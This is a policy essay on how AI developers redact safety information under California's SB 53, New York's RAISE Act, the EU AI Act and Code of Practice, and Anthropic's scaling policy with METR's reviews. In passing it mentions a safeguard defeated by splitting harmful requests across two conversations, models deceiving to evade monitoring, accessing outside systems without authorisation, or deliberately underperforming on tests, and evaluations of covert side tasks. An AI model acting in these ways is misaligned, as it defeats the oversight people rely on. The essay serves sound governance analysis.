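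An unpatched weakness justifies a redaction until the developer fixes it. This is an established custom in software security, where Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI developers can't always meet such a deadline, because a way of phrasing requests that gets past a classifier may work in hundreds of variants, and retraining may block only some of them. The redaction could then last for years. The developer should at least disclose whether the weakness is still open, since that affects how readers will judge the model.

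Biological test questions deserve protection for two reasons. Some of them point towards dangerous laboratory steps, which is a public safety concern. Publication could also spoil the test, because later models may train on the questions. The second reason fits SB 53's list of grounds for redaction less clearly. A developer could argue that losing a good test endangers the public, or claim a trade secret if it owns the questions. Both arguments are plausible for the questions themselves, but they don't justify redacting the number of questions, the qualifications of the people who wrote them, or the scores of the model and of human experts.

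Developers will be most tempted to treat embarrassing information as dangerous when a test result is worrying. If a model beats most specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the score may alarm customers and regulators, but nobody can use it to grow a pathogen. Developers can reply that scores still help attackers choose a target. If one company's filter fails 20% of the time and another's fails 1% of the time, an attacker will choose the first.

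The security argument for redacting a figure is stronger when attackers couldn't easily find out the information for themselves. Anyone with an account can try harmful requests on a public chatbot, so hiding its failure rate protects very little. Outsiders can't easily test the security around a model's weights or the monitoring inside a company, so a thief would learn something new from a figure for those defences. The developer therefore has a better case for giving only a broad range.

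A developer's motives are also open to question if it withholds a type of result that it published when the result was favorable. For example, a developer that published a safeguard's success rate when it was 99% will struggle to explain why a rate of 80% is too dangerous to publish. This inconsistency doesn't prove bad faith, because the lower figure is somewhat more useful to an attacker. A developer can avoid the suspicion by deciding which measures it will publish before it runs the tests.

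### When the decision belongs to the government

A developer can publish a trade secret if it decides the secret isn't worth protecting, but it is not free to disclose classified information and may face criminal penalties if it does.

A developer can't classify its own unfavorable findings. Executive Order 13526, which set out the US classification system in 2009, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. If a developer's staff write their own cyberattack tests and run them on their own model, the results normally aren't classified, however worrying they are. The order also prohibits classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

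The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the government has long held that this includes data produced by private citizens without access to official secrets. A model's answer to a test question could therefore fall under the Act even if the model worked it out from public sources.

A developer's own safety results can also become classified when it tests jointly with a government agency. This may happen if officials supply classified questions or grade a model's answers against classified knowledge. The agency can still agree to release part of the results. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier for nuclear conversations that it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests but did not publish the agency's full list of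 warning signs. Readers got a rough idea of how well the safeguard worked, but they could not check the figure.

If an agency clears the reassuring results of a joint test and keeps the rest classified, a developer could mislead people even if everything it publishes is true. The developer should ask for clearance to say that other results exist. If the agency refuses, the developer shouldn't use the published results as evidence that its model is safe.

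Export controls justify cutting material from public documents less often than one might expect. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, generally don't apply to unclassified information that anyone can freely obtain. They matter more when a developer shares unpublished technology with a few people, because showing it to a foreign reviewer can count as an export even if the reviewer is in San Francisco. The separate rules on arms exports, which cover technical data about weapons, are stricter. The State Department has taken the position that a company needs approval before making such data public.

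Some joint tests involve no classified or export-controlled information, but the agency still asks the developer to keep the results private. If the developer has signed an agreement to do so, its duty comes from that contract. It could still redact the results under SB 53 if publishing them would harm US national security, but it would have to show the harm and couldn't rely on the agency's preference alone.

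### Promises to other companies

Developers license data from other companies and hire outside firms to test their models, usually under non-disclosure agreements. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, explains that a developer subject to SB 53 may therefore breach an agreement by redacting too little or violate the statute by redacting more than necessary.

These agreements usually contain an exception for disclosures that the law compels. SB 53 compels some disclosures and encourages others, and Martinez thinks the usual exception probably doesn't cover the voluntary kind. A developer's own contracts could therefore forbid it from publishing more than the law requires. Martinez recommends that companies write exceptions for disclosures that SB 53 permits as well as those it requires. She also suggests that they consider notifying each other before publication.

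A contract is a weaker reason for secrecy than a legal prohibition because the developer could have negotiated different terms and can still ask the other company for permission to publish. Breaking the contract may cost the developer money, but it usually isn't a crime. If a confidentiality agreement were enough to justify a redaction, a developer could require every outside tester to sign one that bound both sides, then cite it whenever a test went badly. SB 53 closes most of this loophole by leaving contracts off its list of grounds for redaction.

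The law still protects the other company's trade secrets, and a testing firm's question set could easily be one. The firm's finding that the developer's model has a serious problem would be much harder to defend as the firm's secret.

### A test for a redaction

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any redaction. The first is what harm publication would do, including who would cause it and how. xAI lost its bid for an injunction partly because it described what rivals might gain from AI datasets in general rather than from its own. The second is whether a narrower redaction, such as one that leaves a range or a yes-or-no answer, would prevent the harm. The third is whether the missing content could change a competent reader's judgement of the risk, which would make the redaction material.

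| Passage | Harm from publishing it | Narrower cut | Is the missing content material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computing figure | Rivals learn about cost and efficiency | A range, or a multiple of the last model | Rarely, once readers have the range |
| Name of a licensed data source | Rivals may buy the same data | The type of source | Rarely |
| Whether the developer removed hazardous data | Very little | None needed | Yes |
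| Working method of defeating a safeguard | Attackers copy it | Cut the method, and publish how often it works and whether it still does | Rarely, once readers have those facts |
| Poor result on a safety test | Mostly embarrassment | None needed | Yes |
| Classified test result | The government makes this judgement | An unclassified summary, if the agency agrees | Often |

A material redaction can still be justified. Suppose a developer finds a flaw that would let someone disable its internal monitoring, can't fix it quickly, and can't describe it even in general terms without revealing how to exploit it. Publishing the passage would be dangerous and a narrower redaction wouldn't be enough, so the developer should redact it. But it shouldn't publish an unqualified claim that its monitoring is reliable. It can add that the redacted material weakens the claim, which would help an attacker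 very little. If even that would reveal too much, it should remove the claim from the public version as well.

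## What may a developer withhold from a government body?

A passage too dangerous to publish can still go to officials, who must keep it confidential and may be able to act on it. The redaction clauses in California and New York apply when a developer publishes a document, so as written they don't let the developer redact what it sends the state. But the two states require such short filings that a developer seldom needs to redact anything. The European Union requires far more and allows very few redactions.

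### California's confidential filings

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. It also requires all frontier developers to report any critical safety incident to the office. An incident report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

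The argument that developers have no right to redact these filings starts with the statute's wording. The redaction right covers documents that a developer "publishes", but a developer *transmits* its summaries of internal risk. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, 22757.13, which has no redaction clause. The Legislature exempted both kinds of filing from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request official documents, because it found that the filings "may contain information that could threaten public safety" if the public saw them. If developers could remove such information before filing, the state would have much less need to keep the filings secret.

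SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a developer to redact a filing, but the argument against redaction is stronger. An incident report with the essential facts blacked out would hardly be a "plain statement", and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to transmit a compliant document.

It helps officials very little, though, because SB 53 doesn't define "summary" and the developer that writes one chooses what to leave out. The official summary of Model K omitted, without any redaction, the trick that defeated the model's safeguard nine times in ten. The ban on misleading statements applies to summaries too, but an official would usually need the full assessment to recognise a misleading one, and SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand it. The act also doesn't let officials see the unredacted version of a published framework on request.

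A developer also has no duty to report many serious incidents. It must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives it to get around monitoring, it must report this only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic probably had no duty to report the unauthorised access to outside systems that it disclosed in July 2026. As far as the public knows, the access injured nobody and caused far less than the billion dollars of damage in the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

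Federal arrangements could keep still more from the state. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer that has promised a federal agency to keep the results of a joint test secret may therefore be able to leave them out of its California filings, even if they aren't classified. The same provision could let it withhold the results from the public without showing that publication would harm national security. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to send California a copy of their reports.

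Employees are a partial check on what a developer withholds. A developer may not stop staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. One of these employees who knew that a summary concealed a failed safeguard could report it if she had reasonable cause to believe that it involved such a violation or danger.

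### The access that New York gave up

New York nearly gave its officials much more access. Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, a developer would have published its safety protocol with redactions and sent the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Officials could have asked to see the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law", according to the text that AGORA reproduced. A developer could not have refused just to protect a trade secret, because federal law doesn't generally require a company to hide its own secrets from officials. This right would have covered the protocol but not the test records, which the developer would only have had to keep.

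The final act has no such right. Large developers will instead send the new office in the Department of Financial Services confidential summaries of the risk from internal use of their models, and all frontier developers will report critical safety incidents there. The definition of an incident is now the same as California's. The 2025 text would have covered the theft of model weights even if no one had been injured, as long as the theft was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

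The two states will handle these filings somewhat differently:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
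| Staff who may read internal-use reports | Those with a "specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |
| Filings that officials may pass on | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Trade secrets and security risks when passing them on | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them |
| Incident reports under an approved federal rule | The state need not receive a copy | The developer must send the office a copy |

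California officials may share certain filings with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list of those filings leaves out the internal-use summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) likewise describes the sharing power as covering incident reports. New York's office can share the summaries too, and has more freedom to decide when. Sharing them should help a second agency notice a risk, but a developer that expects more people to read its summary has more reason to keep it vague.

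New York's secrecy rule may also contain a drafting error. The act exempts from public-records requests "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" under section 1421, but in the text printed by the New York State Senate, the duty to send summaries of these assessments is in section 1422. In California's law, the cross-reference points to the correct section. A journalist could argue that New York's exemption doesn't cover the summaries. But a court would probably read the clause as the legislature evidently meant it, and the state's general records law separately exempts trade secrets.

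The new office could recover part of the lost access by making rules. The act lets it consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Because the redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, the office could argue that a framework sent to it must be complete. Developers would probably reply that the 2025 text included a right of access and the legislature removed it. For now, each large developer must name a contact to receive the office's inquiries, but the act does not say that the contact must answer them.

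### What the EU's AI Office receives uncut

Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice promise to give the full text of their safety frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it when it came out in July 2025.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, signatories commit to providing "(unredacted) access" to a framework or framework update within five business days of confirming it. They make a similar commitment for Model Reports under Measure 7.7, but may make redactions that national security laws require, according to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code.

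A signatory must provide the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 more business days, as long as it sends an interim report straight away. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable but needn't include the test results. Officials may therefore have the developer's argument without most of the evidence for about three weeks after the model goes on sale.

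The full report contains much of what developers cut from public documents. It must cover the limitations of the model's safeguards, the security around its weights, and all the test results that matter for understanding its systemic risks. It includes randomly chosen examples of test inputs and outputs. Signatories must describe at a high level how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, and summarise any new architecture that materially improves on the state of the art. Competitors would learn a lot from those plans, but the Code does not let a signatory withhold them from the AI Office as trade secrets.

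The national security exception depends on the laws "to which Signatories are subject", so an American developer can use it for results that the United States has classified. As under SB 53's redaction clause, a US agency's preference for secrecy, or a contract with the agency, probably wouldn't be enough. European officials would have trouble checking such a claim, because the same American law would forbid the developer to show them the text. Measure 7.7 doesn't require a signatory to identify the law or describe what it removed, so the AI Office would have to ask for that information.

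A signatory includes outside testers' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the testers keep control over publication. A developer could therefore withhold a critical report by citing its agreement with the tester. It would still have to include the relevant results in its own report, so the AI Office should see the scores even if it doesn't see the tester's interpretation of them.

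Signatories to the Code may redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires, for example to protect personal data. US secrecy law isn't EU law, so on paper an American developer may redact less from an incident report than from a Model Report. The Code also covers incidents that SB 53 doesn't. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement, whether or not anyone was hurt.

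California still receives information about internal use that the AI Office may not receive. SB 53's quarterly summaries specifically cover internal use, whereas the deadline for a Model Report depends on when the developer places the model on the market, which might never happen if only the developer's staff use it.

### What the public summary may leave out

The European public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary must give high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory needn't publish one if, under the Code's test, the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that the signatory has already found to be safe.

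A signatory may remove "sensitive commercial information" and details that would weaken its safeguards or security. Under SB 53, commercial sensitivity alone does not justify a redaction. OpenAI uses one document for both regimes, so it could not redact a passage on that ground alone.

The Code also does not include California's requirement that developers explain redactions, so a developer could publish a summary without showing where it had removed a poor result. European readers are protected by officials' access to the original, which officials can compare with the summary. Californian readers should get an explanation of any redaction, but possibly no official has read the missing text.

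### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission can also request information that a developer hasn't volunteered, even if the developer didn't sign the Code. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must draw up under the act, and any additional information it needs to check compliance. The provider "shall supply the information requested". Each request must state its purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 has no redaction clause, so a developer that blacked out part of a requested document would risk a fine for giving an incomplete answer.

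Developers can object to a request mainly by arguing that the Commission doesn't need the information. Under AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories keep a standard set of facts about each model and promise to provide them by the deadline in a request. The form for recording these facts, in the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, limits such requests to what is "strictly necessary" for officials' work at the time. A company could use that phrase to resist a very broad request, but could hardly use it to withhold a safety test from officials investigating the model's safety.

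The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model when the documents don't give it enough information to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and the Commission can request access to source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, since the logs could reveal what the evaluators suspect. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

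Testing a model is still a poor substitute for reading what the developer already knows. Officials who evaluated Model K without the missing passage would find the weakness only if they thought of splitting a harmful request across two conversations. They might instead try hundreds of harmful requests, each within a single conversation, and be wrongly reassured when the filter blocked nearly all of them.

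The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). On August 26, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. The requests, which a Commission spokesman described, followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

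The Commission's request for information was its first regulatory move under the AI Act. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* cautions that the request was not a public finding against any company. It doesn't say which documents the companies handed over or whether any of them objected.

An unredacted report does little good unless the Commission has enough expert staff to question it and use the answers. In July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduced.

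### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, except in cases set out in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission have the same duty and must also have proper security arrangements.

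Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticized this arrangement a year before the enforcement powers began. It argued that officials must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", which the act does not define, while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming that information is confidential. The concern is reasonable, because a dispute over the scope of a request can delay an investigation even if the company eventually loses.

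But the criticism seems to overstate what a developer can refuse. Article 91 obliges the developer to provide information, and Article 78 governs how officials treat it once they have it. Similarly, the 2026 regulation allows very deep access to a model and binds the people who have that access to secrecy. A trade secret claim gives the Commission a reason to store a document carefully, but it doesn't excuse the developer from providing it.

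### What developers show government testers voluntarily

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025) test frontier models by agreement with developers. The experts who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter remarked that the British institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". A developer can withhold whatever it likes from either body, or decline to take part.

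Some developers have nevertheless shown them a great deal. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with the two institutes. Anthropic wrote that it had shared versions of its models without safeguards, details of how its safeguards worked, and vulnerabilities it already knew about. OpenAI wrote that it had given the British testers models that don't refuse harmful requests, prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, and the reasoning of its misuse monitor.

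These testers learned far more about the companies' safeguards than California officials would from a summary under SB 53. The developers had a good reason to be open, because the testers found weaknesses for them to fix. But that incentive works best for technical flaws. A company has much less reason to volunteer an internal memo arguing for a delayed release, and a testing institute may never find out that the memo exists.

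The published accounts also come from the companies, which chose what to describe. They are good evidence that developers can share sensitive material with a government without publishing it, but weaker evidence of how much the companies held back.

### Could officials keep the material safe?

The best argument for withholding dangerous details from officials is that someone might steal the details. Confidentiality laws work well against public-records requests and reasonably well against leaks by officials, but they do little to stop hackers. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which hackers had obtained documents about the Covid-19 vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. The companies had to submit such material to get their vaccine approved, and the agency had a duty to keep it confidential, but some of the documents appeared online the following month.

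The damage to an AI developer from a similar theft would depend on what officials held. A thief who copied California's incident forms and quarterly summaries would probably learn little that helped with an attack. A Model Report that candidly described a safeguard's limitations would be much more useful to them. Under the EU's approach, officials have a better chance of catching a bad redaction, but they also hold more sensitive information that could be stolen.

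The law better protects commercial secrets, which usually keep their legal protection when disclosed in confidence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found that Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy for data it had submitted while a federal statute promised confidentiality, so the government might owe compensation for disclosing it. A developer could make a similar argument if California released one of its filings. But compensation would be of little use if attackers learned from the filing how to get past a biological safeguard.

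Sharing between agencies weakens some of these protections. California's exemption from its own records law doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a copy. The federal Freedom of Information Act would apply instead, and its exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information might not cover every safety failure in an incident report.

In the EU, if the Commission opened proceedings against a developer's rival and had the developer's documents on file, the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read them unredacted. The Commission would have to know their names in advance, and they couldn't pass on what they read. In exceptional cases, the Commission could redact a document or refuse access. The implementing regulation treats companies that voluntarily supply documents for such proceedings as having agreed to these rules, so a developer should ask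 about them before volunteering anything.

A developer and a regulator can reduce the risk of theft without removing evidence by agreeing that officials will read the most dangerous pages in a secure room and not keep a copy. The EU Code leaves some room for this because it requires signatories to provide "access" to their Model Reports, for example through a public link or a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. If the AI Office agreed, Model K's developer could send the report with the failure rate included and show officials the split requests in person. Officials would then know that the safeguard failed nine times in ten, without keeping files that could show a thief how it failed.

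## What do reviewers invited by a developer see, and how do they judge its redactions?

Outside reviewers see only what the developer agrees to show them, whereas officials can insist on seeing a document when a law, or a code the developer has signed, entitles them to it. Anthropic has published detailed rules on what invited reviewers may read and publish. METR has reviewed several of the company's risk reports and disclosed the terms on which it did so, which helps readers judge how much weight to give its approval of a redaction.

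### What Anthropic may cut from each copy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, lists four reasons for redacting the public copy: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and people's privacy.

Anthropic's grounds for redaction here are broader than SB 53 would allow. It counts a contract with another company as a legal obligation, although SB 53 doesn't list contracts as a ground. It also groups "other confidential business information" with intellectual property, even if the information isn't a trade secret. Anthropic's list is open-ended, so the company could redact a passage for an unlisted reason.

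In return, Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction. It also aims to give a brief justification, which it expects will often be "very high-level". It made the disclosure promise only in July, although it says its previous report already met that standard. The promise doesn't cover where a redaction is, so Anthropic arguably kept it when it cut caveats on six of ten security controls in its August report without identifying the six.

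External reviewers get a fuller copy than the public does. Anthropic says it will redact their copy only to obey a legal prohibition or to preserve its legal rights, for example if sharing a passage would endanger its right to treat it as confidential. It expects such cases to be uncommon, and says it won't withhold material from reviewers merely because it is sensitive or might leak. It is unclear whether a contract can create a "legal prohibition" under the policy. If it can, a business partner's confidentiality clause could keep a passage from reviewers as well as from the public.

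Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. It then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive will normally have approved the report by then, so the reviewers are commenting on a decision already made. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

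Since July the policy has expressly let Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. This lets a biologist read the biology sections and a security specialist the security sections. But if one reviewer learned that someone could switch off the company's monitoring from an ordinary staff laptop, and another read an argument that the monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, neither would know that the laptop problem undermines the argument.

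In their published comments, reviewers may not reveal confidential information, such as intellectual property or a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic says it won't otherwise restrict them, even if they want to complain about its conduct during the review.

### When a review is mandatory

Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". If the report meets just one of these conditions, a review is optional unless the Trust requests one.

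A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It does so if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also covers a doubling in the speed of AI progress, whether it has happened or Anthropic expects it to, if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

A report is significantly redacted if the cuts remove information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important and leave readers of the public version unable to meaningfully decide whether they agree with the conclusions. This is a higher bar than materiality, because a material redaction may still leave readers with enough evidence to form a view.

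Both conditions leave gaps. "Highly capable" refers only to AI research, so Anthropic could publish a report on a model that helps experts design new pathogens, redact all the biological test results, and have no duty to bring in a reviewer. If the drafters instead left those results out from the start, the report wouldn't count as "significantly redacted", because that condition covers only redactions.

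The people who apply the definition are also mostly insiders. The chief executive, the board, the Trust and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can each declare a report significantly redacted. This is a safeguard, because a worried board wouldn't have to persuade the chief executive. But they have to imagine what an external researcher would think, and external researchers can't make the declaration themselves.

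The Trust can fill some of these gaps. Since April 29, 2026, it has been able to request a public or private review of any risk report, and it must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It did not request a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, Zvi (2026) wrote that if he were a trustee, he would at minimum request one next time.

The August report was a good candidate for external review, because Anthropic had just corrected its February verdict and had redacted one incident in full. But according to The Next Web, the company also reported that its models had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It therefore presumably didn't consider any of them highly capable, and if so, an external review wouldn't have been mandatory however much it redacted.

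### The employees who read the uncut report

Until July, Anthropic was supposed to share the unredacted report with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share that version with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a "minimally-redacted" copy. The company said that some information material to the risk assessment is sensitive enough that fewer people should see it, especially as its workforce grows.

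The change matters because the policy relies on these employees to notice excessive redaction. They can compare the public version with the original and object if the public version would mislead an outsider. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can report to someone other than the officer in charge of it.

The policy doesn't specify how Anthropic picks the 200 employees. If it chose mainly people who had worked on the report, they would be the least likely to think it misleading. A random selection from across the company would be a better check, although many of those chosen might not understand the technical passages.

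Drafters might also be more candid in the uncut report if fewer people could read it. If every colleague were going to read it, a drafter might leave out a method for disabling the company's monitoring, and then external reviewers wouldn't see it either. The July change could help or hurt, depending on whether drafters use the extra secrecy to write down more.

### How METR judged the marked redactions

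METR first reviewed both the unredacted and redacted versions of an Anthropic report in 2025. In this pilot report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft, along with its proposed cuts and replacement text. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on October 28.

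Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four criteria, which it has since written into its policy:

- **Scope:** what kinds of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company gave.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether a cut bears on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

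METR found the redactions relatively small in scope. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. METR thought it valuable to confirm this publicly, because readers could then be fairly sure that the redactions didn't affect other parts of the text.

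METR also accepted both of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, misuse and commercial sensitivity. It judged the balance reasonable because publishing the passages would plausibly have helped competitors and done little or nothing for safety or transparency.

METR identified only two kinds of material redaction. The first was Anthropic's estimate of the increase in "effective compute" behind Opus 4, which METR relied on in judging how capable the model was. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it reflects better methods as well as more hardware. The second was a set of details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR relied on in deciding that the report's conclusions also held for Opus 4.1.

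METR still thought Anthropic was right to redact the figures, but recommended that it summarise them. Anthropic then revised the public report to disclose that it had given METR an estimate and some details of the differences. Readers now knew what kind of evidence they were missing, but they still had to trust the estimate, as did METR, which could not directly verify it.

In March 2026 METR applied the same criteria to the five redactions in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it made four of them to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public safety redaction. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk.

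But METR added that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside, which implies that the company had redacted more than it needed to. METR didn't say which passage it meant, so readers can't press Anthropic to restore that information. Identifying the passage would have revealed nothing confidential and made the criticism much more useful.

### Evidence that never reached the report

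METR's conclusions about Opus 4.6 depended more on what Anthropic told it privately than on the redacted passages, which METR wrote "did not have a large influence." The reviewers sent more than two dozen questions, and the answers led them to drop some objections and soften others.

One answer concerned a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In the public report, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as significantly better at this than earlier models. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

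METR published that exchange, so the public learned about the flawed experiment from the review. Making such problems public is one of the most useful things an external reviewer can do. But METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in its report, because it was judging only the redactions.

That gap became more important in METR's next review, which covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in the section that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did not judge any redactions, because Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any. Yet the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the company's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and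 a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

The survey was Anthropic's main evidence. Sixteen employees judged whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR obtained the questions and details of how the company had followed up, and found several problems that readers of the report could not have seen:

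- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%.
- The title of the survey named the safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to rule out, and a label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic contacted the five employees whose first answers implied a higher risk and asked them to clarify. It had disclosed this in the model's system card, but METR thought that such conversations could push people towards reassuring answers.
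- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

METR saw no reason to believe Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had read only summaries of the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. Even so, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

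This section was less transparent to its readers than the Opus 4.6 report, even though it had fewer redactions than that report's five. Readers got a one-sentence summary of a flawed survey, with no sign that important details were missing. Anthropic may have seen no need for more, since a summary is normal in a long report and the company handed over the questionnaire. But the four criteria apply only to redactions, so METR could follow them perfectly and never consider the omission.

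Reviewers could fix this by asking whether the report contains the evidence a reader needs to check each important claim. Anthropic has a policy that comes close, under which reviewers judge whether a report has enough information to assess the risks. But METR has interpreted a similar criterion narrowly. In its updated May review, METR did not object to how Anthropic presented the available evidence, even though it thought that evidence was too weak to establish the conclusion.

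Anthropic's August experiment with Mythos 5 went further by asking the model to look for omissions as well as excessive redactions. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. METR has not described such free access to the company's records. One of the model's criticisms was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", partly because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

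The exercise suggests how much a reviewer could find by searching the records instead of asking questions about a finished report. It can't replace an external review, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, the report was about the safety of closely related models, and Anthropic decided whether to publish the result.

### Confirmations in place of documents

A reviewer who can't search a developer's records can ask the developer to confirm specific facts. METR did this with an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and gave Anthropic a similar one for the pilot report. The developer marks whether each statement on the checklist is true and explains briefly, but doesn't have to hand over the supporting documents.

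METR published the statements it put to Anthropic. Some were about training, such as whether the company had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability. Others were about testing, such as whether staff had ever seen the model deliberately perform badly. In a catch-all statement, Anthropic had to say whether it knew of anything else researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities could be.

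The catch-all deals well with omissions. A developer that stays silent about an unfavourable result may not have said anything false. If it then confirms that it has shared everything essential, it has made a false statement, and employees who know about the result can recognise the lie. METR asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to staff for this reason.

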